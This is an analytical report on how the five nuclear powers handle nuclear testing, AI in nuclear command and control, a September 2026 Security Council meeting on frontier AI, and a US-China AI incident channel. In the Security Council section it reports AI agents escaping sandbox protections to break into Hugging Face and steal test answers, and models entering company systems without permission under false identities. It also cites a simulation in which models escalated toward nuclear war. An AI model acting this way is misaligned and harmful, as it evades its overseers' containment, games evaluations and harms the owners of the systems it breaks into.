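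The dispute over nuclear testing is more discouraging than the one over arsenals because testing used to be an easy subject. All five states say they observe the same standard, none has to give up a weapon to keep it, and they jointly endorsed their testing moratoriums in 2016. Unequal arsenals cannot explain the dispute. Nor can the war in Ukraine, since the main accusation is by the United States against China. The main obstacles seem to be distrust between Washington and Beijing and both governments' preference for arguing in public.

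### Ranking the causes

The best-supported explanation is that the five states were unwilling to accept new obligations. This explains why they achieved so little of substance in good years as well as bad, and why they could still work together in 2026 to remove commitments from a draft.

Hostility among the members was the second reason the forum stalled, and the war in Ukraine did more damage than any other episode. The principals met once during the pause of 2017 and 2018, but stopped meeting altogether after the invasion in February 2022. Without the invasion they would probably have continued, and the five might have held their promised public event on doctrine. They are much less likely to have agreed on limits or inspections, since they had not come close in the previous thirteen years.

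Weak design ranks third because it made the other problems worse. China restarted the forum largely by calling meetings, so a fixed schedule might well have shortened the pause, but Russia and China would still not have thought accident response worth discussing. The inequality of arsenals ranks fourth because it mainly blocks negotiations that the forum was never meant to conduct. The end of New START ranks last because it came so late, although it may do more harm in future by giving all five states a reason to build up their arsenals.

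This ranking is least certain in placing hostility above weak design. Neither France nor Russia has fully explained in public why it called no conference in 2017 or 2018. If they did not want to meet with a rival, hostility belongs above design, but if their ministers had other priorities and nothing obliged them to act, the forum's design was more to blame.

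## AI in nuclear command and control: the one AI question the five have touched

The five are reluctant to accept new obligations, but promising that a human, rather than AI, will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons would require them to give up very little. Britain, France and the United States made that promise together in 2022, and Xi Jinping endorsed a narrower version with Joe Biden in 2024. As late as October 2025, researchers at SIPRI found no clear official Russian position and no joint statement by the five.

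Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state orders, uses or holds back its nuclear weapons. Specialists often call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese term refers mainly to software for technical control systems, while the American definition covers everything from watching for attacks to planning and directing forces. A promise about AI in "nuclear command and control" could therefore cover more for the United States than for China.

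### Where AI enters, and what can go wrong

Simple AI has been part of nuclear command and control for decades. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) explains that during the Cold War, rule-based software, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, helped with the logistics of launch orders and with aiming missiles. Such software works well when the inputs are predictable. Newer models learn patterns from data and can do far more, but even their designers often cannot explain how a model reached an answer. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command was considering "all possible technologies" to modernise nuclear command and control, while keeping a human in the loop.

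In early warning, satellites and radars watch for missile launches and software sorts the signals. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated system, Oko, reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A modern model could make a similar mistake, and operators might not be able to find out why in the few minutes available. There are also few past nuclear crises to train it on. It could also miss a real attack while officers trust it because it shows no warning. Su and colleagues point out that fear of missing an attack may push governments to automate faster. Mistakes are most dangerous in a state that is prepared to launch on warning, although the SIPRI researchers found no direct link yet between AI and such postures.

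Intelligence analysts can use AI to search satellite images for mobile launchers or sonar recordings for submarines. Su and colleagues mention a trial in which Australia, Britain and the United States used it to process sonar data and track Chinese submarines. A model might wrongly classify routine maintenance as preparation to attack, especially if an adversary had tampered with its training data. Leaders might also conclude from its output that they had located all of a rival's weapons and could safely strike first. A rival that believes its weapons are exposed has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it does not know how well the model works.

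Decision-support software condenses reports and compares possible responses. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. A president may make the final decision alone, but if every adviser has relied on the same model, the president is choosing on the basis of one source. Saltini also describes a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts. One model's output justified moving towards nuclear war with the words "I just want to have peace in the world". Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Automation bias may well get worse as models improve, because officers who have repeatedly seen a system be right have less reason to question it.

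AI can speed up communication between sensors, commanders and leaders, but attackers can also use it to break into the satellites and cables that carry the information. If a warning centre suddenly lost its data, its staff might think the outage was the first stage of an attack. An intruder who fed the centre normal-looking data would instead give the staff false confidence.

### Who has promised what

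| Date | Who | Form | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Working paper for the Review Conference | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states, including Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan | Non-binding blueprint from a summit on military AI in Seoul | The same |
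| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Both governments' accounts of a meeting in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Understanding described by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent | Major military operations |

In the 2022 text, the three Western governments promised "human control and involvement" in actions that inform a decision on nuclear use as well as those that carry it out. The word "informing" is important because, on a strict reading, it means no model could be the only source of a warning that reached a leader. The narrower Lima wording would allow AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, provided that a human gave the order. The 2022 paper also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options. This was useful because AI may shorten the time for a decision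 even if a human still makes it.

The United States tried to get more states to make the promise but met unexpected resistance. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recount that Washington put the 2022 wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it before the international launch that November. Consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". In closed meetings, officials from states without nuclear weapons objected that a rule about human control might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. This objection makes sense for governments that want nobody to use nuclear weapons, but it also kept a large group of states from signing on to the promise.

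In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. China attended the Seoul summit that September but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi and Biden jointly stressed the need for human control over nuclear use. China was evidently more willing to accept the principle in a bilateral meeting with Biden than in a text that Western and allied governments had drafted.

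Bessent described the most recent understanding on CNBC on 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that their competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

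This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but a treasury secretary's summary in a television interview is weak evidence of what two presidents agreed. In the quoted remarks, the secretary does not mention nuclear weapons or explain what counts as a major operation. "Involved" is also a low standard, because an officer who approved a thousand targets with one click would meet it.

None of these texts provides for verification, and Saltini sees no simple way to check such a promise. Inspectors could count missiles, but to learn how much a state's officers relied on AI, they would have to examine some of its most secret software. The state could also change that software after they left.

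### Russia and the missing five-power statement

The clearest Russian remarks come from General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In December 2024 he told the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that replacing a human in decisions on nuclear use was "currently impractical", because even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks was not yet "fully studied and worked out", and that nuclear weapons needed "constant human attention". Su and colleagues, who quote the interview, still count Russia among the states with no clear official position, alongside India, Israel and North Korea. They are right to be cautious, because Karakaev was describing the current state of the technology and could change his mind when it improves.

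Russian experts broadly agree that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI and Saltini. Russian diplomats, however, dislike the terms other governments use for this idea. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, Russia has called it inappropriate to debate "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement. In October 2026 Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, rejected an immediate ban on such weapons and said existing international law was sufficient, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru.

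The same month, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that Russia consistently emphasises the human role in military AI. Moscow may want humans in charge and still refuse to let foreign governments define what that means. It may also be thinking of particular weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. Any detailed rule on human control would raise questions about how Poseidon operates after it leaves port.

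In November 2026 a Russian commitment seemed possible. On 11 November The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Negotiators preparing for the Shenzhen summit had reportedly turned to AI after Ukraine and the Korean peninsula largely dropped off the agenda. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) reported that, according to the same unnamed sources, working groups had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. China had its own reasons to prefer discussing AI over disarmament. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but China opposed putting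 it on the agenda.

The declaration of 19 November repeated the 2022 sentence on nuclear war, but the text published by Xinhua does not mention AI. A day later, Bessent described an understanding on military AI between only two of the three presidents. A Russian refusal would explain why the declaration omitted AI, but so would a dispute over wording, a lack of time or a leak that exaggerated how far the talks had gone. According to Kommersant, Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, told reporters on 20 November that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone, given the new kinds of weapons that were appearing. His remark hints that Moscow may be unwilling to settle the AI question separately from its other complaints about military technology.

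Russia was not necessarily the only obstacle to a statement by all five. *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary of an expert meeting by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and its partner, reported in mid-2024 that the five had been unable to agree on even a high-level declaration. It attributed their caution to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk. It still considered a declaration achievable because the five had already made such statements individually or, for the three Western states, jointly. This was too optimistic, since SIPRI found no such official statement from Russia more than a year later and Xi's came only in November 2024.

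Su and colleagues consider human control an implicit norm among the five. If so, it is odd that the five have not written it down, since a joint statement without verification would hardly restrict them. They may fear that such a statement would lead to questions about their systems, as Britain and France feared of the statement on nuclear war before they accepted it.

### What outside experts asked the five to do

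Experts from all five countries have met to work on the problem. The European Leadership Network ran one of the first projects, with funding from the US State Department. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) reports that the network commissioned surveys of the debates in China, France, Russia and Britain because most of the existing literature concerned the United States. The surveys were presented at a first workshop. A second brought together analysts, military practitioners and people from private companies, including experts from all five states. They played two tabletop exercises in which they had to respond when they believed an adversary had built AI into its nuclear command and control.

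The study found that all five states wanted AI for early detection of threats, a better picture of events and decision support. All five also stressed human oversight, but it was unclear to what extent they meant the same thing by it. Saltini recommended that they quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into nuclear command and control. Her study included a method for scoring a model's risk. For less risky systems, she proposed that governments negotiate bilaterally on human control while experts worked out how to ensure it in practice.

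The Normandy P5 Initiative is a longer series of meetings that the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have run since 2021 for non-government experts from the five countries. At their Geneva roundtable in December 2023, the experts held one session on AI in nuclear command and found it useful enough to make the subject their theme for 2024. They met online in June that year and again in Geneva on 5 and 6 December. The organisers wrote the summaries and did not present them as consensus documents, so only some participants may have supported a given recommendation.

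The December 2024 meeting went further than Saltini had. According to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts observed that neural networks, the technology behind language models and self-driving cars, were too unpredictable for any military system. Governments will not accept that, since armies already use such software widely. The experts' more modest requests deserved an answer from the five:

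- add terms on AI in nuclear command to the P5 glossary, partly as an easy way to start a conversation;
- give the subject to a track for experts that the official P5 process had recently set up;
- hold regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats on it;
- create a quick way to communicate when an AI system malfunctions or is in doubt;
- write joint guidelines against systems that could launch a pre-emptive strike automatically on the basis of a prediction.

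The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, published with the Strategic Foresight Group in February 2025, drew on the dialogue to propose joint declarations by the five, periodic technical meetings and a meeting of senior leaders at least every two years. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also helped to fund the 2024 meetings.

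SIPRI's two 2025 reports, both produced with German government funding, relied more on documents. The March report compared existing initiatives on military AI and found none devoted to nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues concluded that governments needed to move past the phrase "human in the loop" and set limits on the use of AI in nuclear systems. The October report examined official statements, policy papers and scholarship from all nine nuclear-armed states.

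The October report's most practical suggestion was an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, as an achievable first step while no such system was thought to be in operation. The ban might have to cover every autonomous craft that could carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise call a system conventional and load a nuclear warhead later. This breadth makes the ban more useful but harder to accept. Su and colleagues also looked to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea as a model. It regulated how ships and aircraft behaved near one another without requiring either side to give up any of them. A modern version could set rules for how AI-enabled drones behave near nuclear submarines.

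The projects agree closely on the need for human control, but they are not fully independent of one another. Fei Su, the lead author of both SIPRI reports, had co-written the European Leadership Network's survey of Chinese thinking, and SIPRI drew on the network's Russian survey for its account of Russian experts' views. All three projects also had Western sponsors. Their finding that experts agree is credible, but it is less certain that the experts' views reflect what military planners in Moscow or Beijing intend.

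### Has the official P5 process discussed AI?

It is unclear from public evidence whether AI has ever been on the forum's agenda. AI is not one of the five standing items adopted in 2019, and Fu Cong suggested adding it in January 2022. In June 2024 the organisers of the Normandy meetings called the P5 process the "obvious place" for talks on AI in nuclear systems. They also discussed whom the five should send "if talks got started", which implies that talks had not yet begun. The request that December to assign the subject to the experts' track suggests the same. In April 2026 Sahil Shah was still asking for a working group on AI.

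A delegation could have raised AI without making it a separate agenda item. The Dubai meeting on nuclear doctrines came less than three weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima, and it would have been natural to ask the American and Chinese officials there what their leaders had meant. China's short press release does not indicate whether anyone did.

### A starting point for wider AI talks?

Nuclear command has practical advantages as a first subject for AI talks among the five. It fits the forum's mandate, and the officials involved would already know one another. They would have to bring technologists, whom they would also need for any talks on civilian models. Some of the work might be reusable in those talks, such as standards for testing a model or an agreed way to report a malfunction. The subject is also urgent enough to justify talks even if they never led to anything wider.

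But a pledge about launch decisions would not address most of the catastrophic risk from AI. Terrorists could release a pathogen they had designed with a commercial model, or a company could lose control of its model, without any of the five leaders breaking the pledge.

The promise has not spread far on its own, either. The United States requires a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional autonomous ones. In November 2026, more than four years after the Western pledge, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons at a meeting in Geneva, according to Reuters' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Since the principle has not become a binding rule for other weapons, it is unlikely to lead by itself to rules for commercial software. Bessent's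 account is the best evidence to the contrary. It suggests that the United States and China extended a nuclear principle to military operations in general within two years, though even that understanding would not apply to a civilian laboratory.

A better starting point would be cases in which a civilian AI system could set off a nuclear crisis. Criminals might direct an AI agent to break into a network that carried early-warning data, or an agent that had escaped its developer's control might break in. A human would still decide whether to launch, as every pledge requires, but would be looking at corrupted data and might blame a rival government for the intrusion. American and Chinese experts have already discussed a related danger, that third parties might attack nuclear command networks to provoke a war between the two countries.

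The P5 process could take up this danger without a new mandate. To warn one another of such intrusions, the five would have to settle questions about contacts and reporting. Any AI incident raises the same questions, so they could reuse the answers for incidents unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Secrecy would be the main difficulty, since a state that reported an intrusion would reveal a weakness in its defences. The five could limit a first message to when the intrusion began, whether it was continuing and whether the sender suspected the government it was calling. The recipient would learn little about the damaged network but could check whether the intrusion came from its own territory.

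## What the five said about frontier AI at the Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the five governments gave their views on the dangers of frontier AI, including civilian models, at a public meeting of the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI under Britain's presidency in July 2023 and its second under the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The September 2026 meeting was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the risk that humans lose control of them.

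### Why France called the meeting

Barrot (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, said a series of accidents that summer had prompted him. Between 9 and 13 July, models from the American company OpenAI got around the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruding AI agents. Barrot also mentioned versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, that had entered a company's systems without permission and used false identities to try to spread malicious code. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every such incident.

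France also had to show that these events were the Council's business, since the Council's task is to maintain international peace and security. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. That is a good argument about misuse, but it fits the July break-in less well, because nobody had ordered an attack. *Aware but Unwired*, which the same New York University centre published two weeks before the meeting, had pointed out that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct could be attributed to them.

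### What the company heads asked for

Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Three chief executives also briefed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video link.

Bengio was the harshest, telling the ambassadors that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution. He also rejected their claim that competition prevented them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, licensing of frontier AI, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

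Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the executives' requests. Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards, ways for states to assess one another's models and verify promises, and a system for notifying other states of incidents that affect global security. Altman asked for common methods of measuring what models can do, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly discovered weaknesses.

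Delangue was more worried about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. He called for wider use of open-source tools and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), he said Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself in July because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones.

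These requests also suit the people who made them. Large laboratories can meet testing standards more easily than small competitors, and Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models. But the requests are specific enough for governments to accept or refuse, and the five could set up Altman's secure channels or Amodei's notification system without waiting for the rest of the UN.

### The five positions

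| State | Speaker | Who should make the rules | Safety and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot | All states, within the UN, with a global mechanism to govern AI | Capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them |
| United Kingdom | Foreign secretary Ed Miliband | Governments, through one set of global standards pursued in the G20 | Governments should ensure safety, company transparency and readiness for incidents |
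| United States | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios | No new global governance structure | Worries about control do not justify a pause |
| China | Ambassador Fu Cong | States, through a widely agreed framework, with the UN as the main channel | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation |
| Russia | Deputy ambassador Alexander Repkin | Each state for its own controls, with dialogue among governments by consensus | Human control is the main way to reduce risk |

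France and Britain both wanted common rules but chose different places to make them. Barrot compared AI with the atom and urged states to write rules together at the UN. Miliband said AI companies were right to warn that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". He wanted to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies to which all five belong, to agree common rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had announced the plan to the General Assembly the day before, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). In July the previous foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had also used a nuclear comparison, warning against waiting for an AI "Hiroshima" before acting, according to Stan's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (2026).

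Kratsios opposed both plans, saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He offered American technology instead, telling "our allies and partners" that the United States wanted them to share its benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). President Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. Even so, Kratsios objected to dialogue that turned into governance, and the United States reached an agreement with China on AI incidents that same week.

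Fu Cong wanted a global framework but put as much weight on access to technology as on safety. In the text Xinhua published, he defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and condemned exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated in Shanghai. On safety, he asked for better emergency response and firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He said humans must always keep the final decision when militaries use AI.

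Repkin objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he argued that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to impose their approach, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He wanted specialised UN bodies to handle the subject. AI-enabled cyberattacks would go to a new mechanism on information security, and military AI to the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. He also thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a source of risk.

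### Where a closed forum could start

The five came closest to agreement on incidents. China asked for emergency response and cooperation across borders, Britain asked for readiness, and France had called the meeting because of incidents. The United States was arranging notifications with China. Russia was the exception, since Repkin's plan would leave AI-enabled cyberattacks to a UN mechanism open to all states. But he also said that governments should look for and reduce errors in algorithms and data, which is hard to do without some exchange of information when systems cross borders.

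The five were partly talking about different things when they discussed human control, so they agreed on it less than it appears. Britain and France meant control over the most capable models in general. Fu raised it in connection with weapons, and several of Repkin's examples were also military, such as limiting the types of target a system may attack. The most useful item on Repkin's list was the ability to intervene in time and switch a system off, because that matters as much for a commercial model as for a drone. The five could compare how each would order a shutdown, who would carry it out and how they would know it had worked.

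Russia has been somewhat more cooperative on this subject than its general objections suggest. Repkin praised a report that the Geneva expert group had adopted by consensus earlier that month. The report included a working definition of autonomous weapons and parameters for human control. Russia can evidently accept common language about control when it can veto the text, as it could in a forum of the five.

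Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would probably be the easiest to agree on. All five already belong to the 1972 convention that prohibits such weapons, so a promise not to build them with AI would add almost nothing. It would add more if each government also promised to make its companies test, before release, whether their models could help build such weapons.

### Disagreements that would remain

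The dispute over global governance might matter less in private. A consultative forum with no power to bind anyone is far from global governance, so Kratsios's objection would not rule it out. But it would rule out the common standards that France and Britain want as the next step. If the American delegation came only to exchange information and the French came to prepare rules, they would have the same argument in private.

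Competition over technology would also remain. China wants other countries to be free to buy its AI products, and the United States wants its partners to use American ones. Each government would therefore have a commercial reason to doubt the other's safety proposals. If Washington suggested testing open models more strictly before release, Beijing could suspect it of trying to keep cheap Chinese models off the market. Holding the talks in private would do little to dispel that suspicion, even if it were wrong.

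A private five-power forum would be harder to justify than the Council meeting because it would be far less inclusive, and three of its five members would be Western allies. Repkin complained of "closed-door" summits on military AI to which Western states had not invited most developing countries, and he said dialogue must be inclusive. Fu's remark about small circles was aimed at technology blocs, not diplomatic consultations, and he had suggested in 2022 that the P5 process discuss AI. But China would still have to explain to developing countries why it had joined such an exclusive group.

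Despite these principles, Russia and China have met in small groups when it suited them. They held three-way talks with the United States before the Shenzhen summit in November. Their objection to exclusivity is therefore more likely to affect what they call a forum, and how much they tell others about it, than whether they attend.

### Speeches for the record and private talks

Speakers at the Council addressed people outside the room as well as one another. Kratsios spoke to allies who might buy American technology, and Repkin to developing countries that resent their lack of seats. Such speeches reliably show what a government is willing to defend in public, but they are a poor guide to what it would accept in a negotiation. That week, for example, the United States opposed global governance in a New York speech and also made an agreement with Beijing on incidents.

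At the 2009 London doctrine exchange, by contrast, Britain asked what each state found hardest to disclose and got informative answers. Asking the same question about AI might be more useful than another round of statements. A delegation could ask, for instance, whether another government can make a company shut down a model at night or over a weekend.

But the public meeting had advantages. The Council heard from the people who run the companies, while the P5 process consists of officials. Officials in a closed forum on AI would need the companies' knowledge, but they might be reluctant to let an American executive listen to Chinese and Russian diplomats, or to bring executives from their own countries. Publicity also creates some pressure to disclose incidents. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government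 website in June. Officials in a closed forum could keep a similar case from the public indefinitely.

The speakers were generally more senior than those in the recent P5 process, but their ranks varied. Britain and France sent foreign ministers, while Russia sent a deputy ambassador. Kratsios was the only one of the five whose main job is technology.

### The outcome, and the debate in November

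The meeting was a briefing, and neither the Associated Press nor Xinhua reported a resolution or a joint statement. *Aware but Unwired* had concluded beforehand that the permanent members lacked the consensus to create a new Council body on AI, and had recommended more modest steps, such as regular briefings. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". The American speech gives little support for calling it irreversible. The meeting did put the positions of all five governments on record, so other states can now quote them.

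Some governments have preferred to work in coalitions. On 31 December 2025 four Council members issued a statement on AI and international security, which Slovenia initiated and Denmark, France and Greece supported, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. France was the only one of the five to join. Finland and Norway have separately called for control of frontier AI, and it is unconfirmed which of the five signed that call. A British or French signature would match what those governments told the Council, while an American one would be a change of position.

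The Council returned to technology on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His proposals were close to the French position and to what Kratsios had rejected two months earlier. Guterres said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility, but he expected much of the work to happen in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and the scientific panel, which gives every country the same evidence. Russia had endorsed both in July, according to Sputnik.

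In late November a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, Kommersant reported. The draft left out military uses, and a Russian diplomat complained that Western states had tried to obstruct it. Repkin had insisted in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, yet Russia was willing to see its own draft adopted with fewer states in favor than opposed or abstaining.

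Britain continued with its G20 plan. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had written to him about companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The same day, he urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A proposed "Manchester Compact" would add incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes (*UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

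Three days earlier, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Office had said that full details of its priorities would come after the G20 summit in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judged that Britain could lead on preventing loss of control but needed the support of the United States and China. Incident reporting is the part of the Compact most likely to interest both countries. A single set of global standards would require the United States to accept something that Kratsios had told the Council it would not accept.

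## The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 23 September 2026, the day of the Security Council meeting, Xi Jinping began a three-day state visit to the United States. By 26 September, Washington and Beijing had both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel, a standing line through which one government alerts another when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. Of all the agreements among any of the five powers, this one is the closest to a five-power channel on AI.

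### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their Beijing summit in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks would be the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation.

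The choice of Bessent made officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for the subject. On 20 September he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a day of trade talks and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in those meetings. Four days later China's Ministry of Commerce called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

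A treasury secretary and a vice-premier outrank everyone known to have led a delegation to the P5 process. They could also get an answer from their presidents within days, which arms control directors usually cannot do.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate lists of results from the summit rather than a joint text, but the sentences on AI are nearly identical. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).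 The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Officials probably agreed on the sentences beforehand and then used their own government's name for the technology.

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", which he has said he dislikes. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese ministry did not use it. When Bessent spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence" in November, Xinhua's reporters changed it to "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). Xi may have accepted the term in conversation without wanting it in Chinese documents, or the White House may have overstated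 what he accepted.

The channel's name could affect what it covers. Under the researchers' definition, an "SI incident" would involve only the most advanced systems, and a government could argue that no such system existed yet. An "AI incident" could be as minor as a driverless car hitting a lamp post. The negotiators could avoid this problem by attaching a list of reportable events, which the officials on duty would follow whatever the channel was called.

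The Chinese ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how that arrangement would relate to the AI channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network, officials would need to know which of the two lines to use.

The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than it would be under personal diplomacy between two leaders.

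### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

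An exchange on testing might prevent more harm than the channel, which governments would use only after something had gone wrong. But so far the exchange is only an American expectation. China's published summary of the September agreement does not mention testing, and neither does Shi and Liu's account of the speech. Beijing is likely to be cautious, because it argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

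Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

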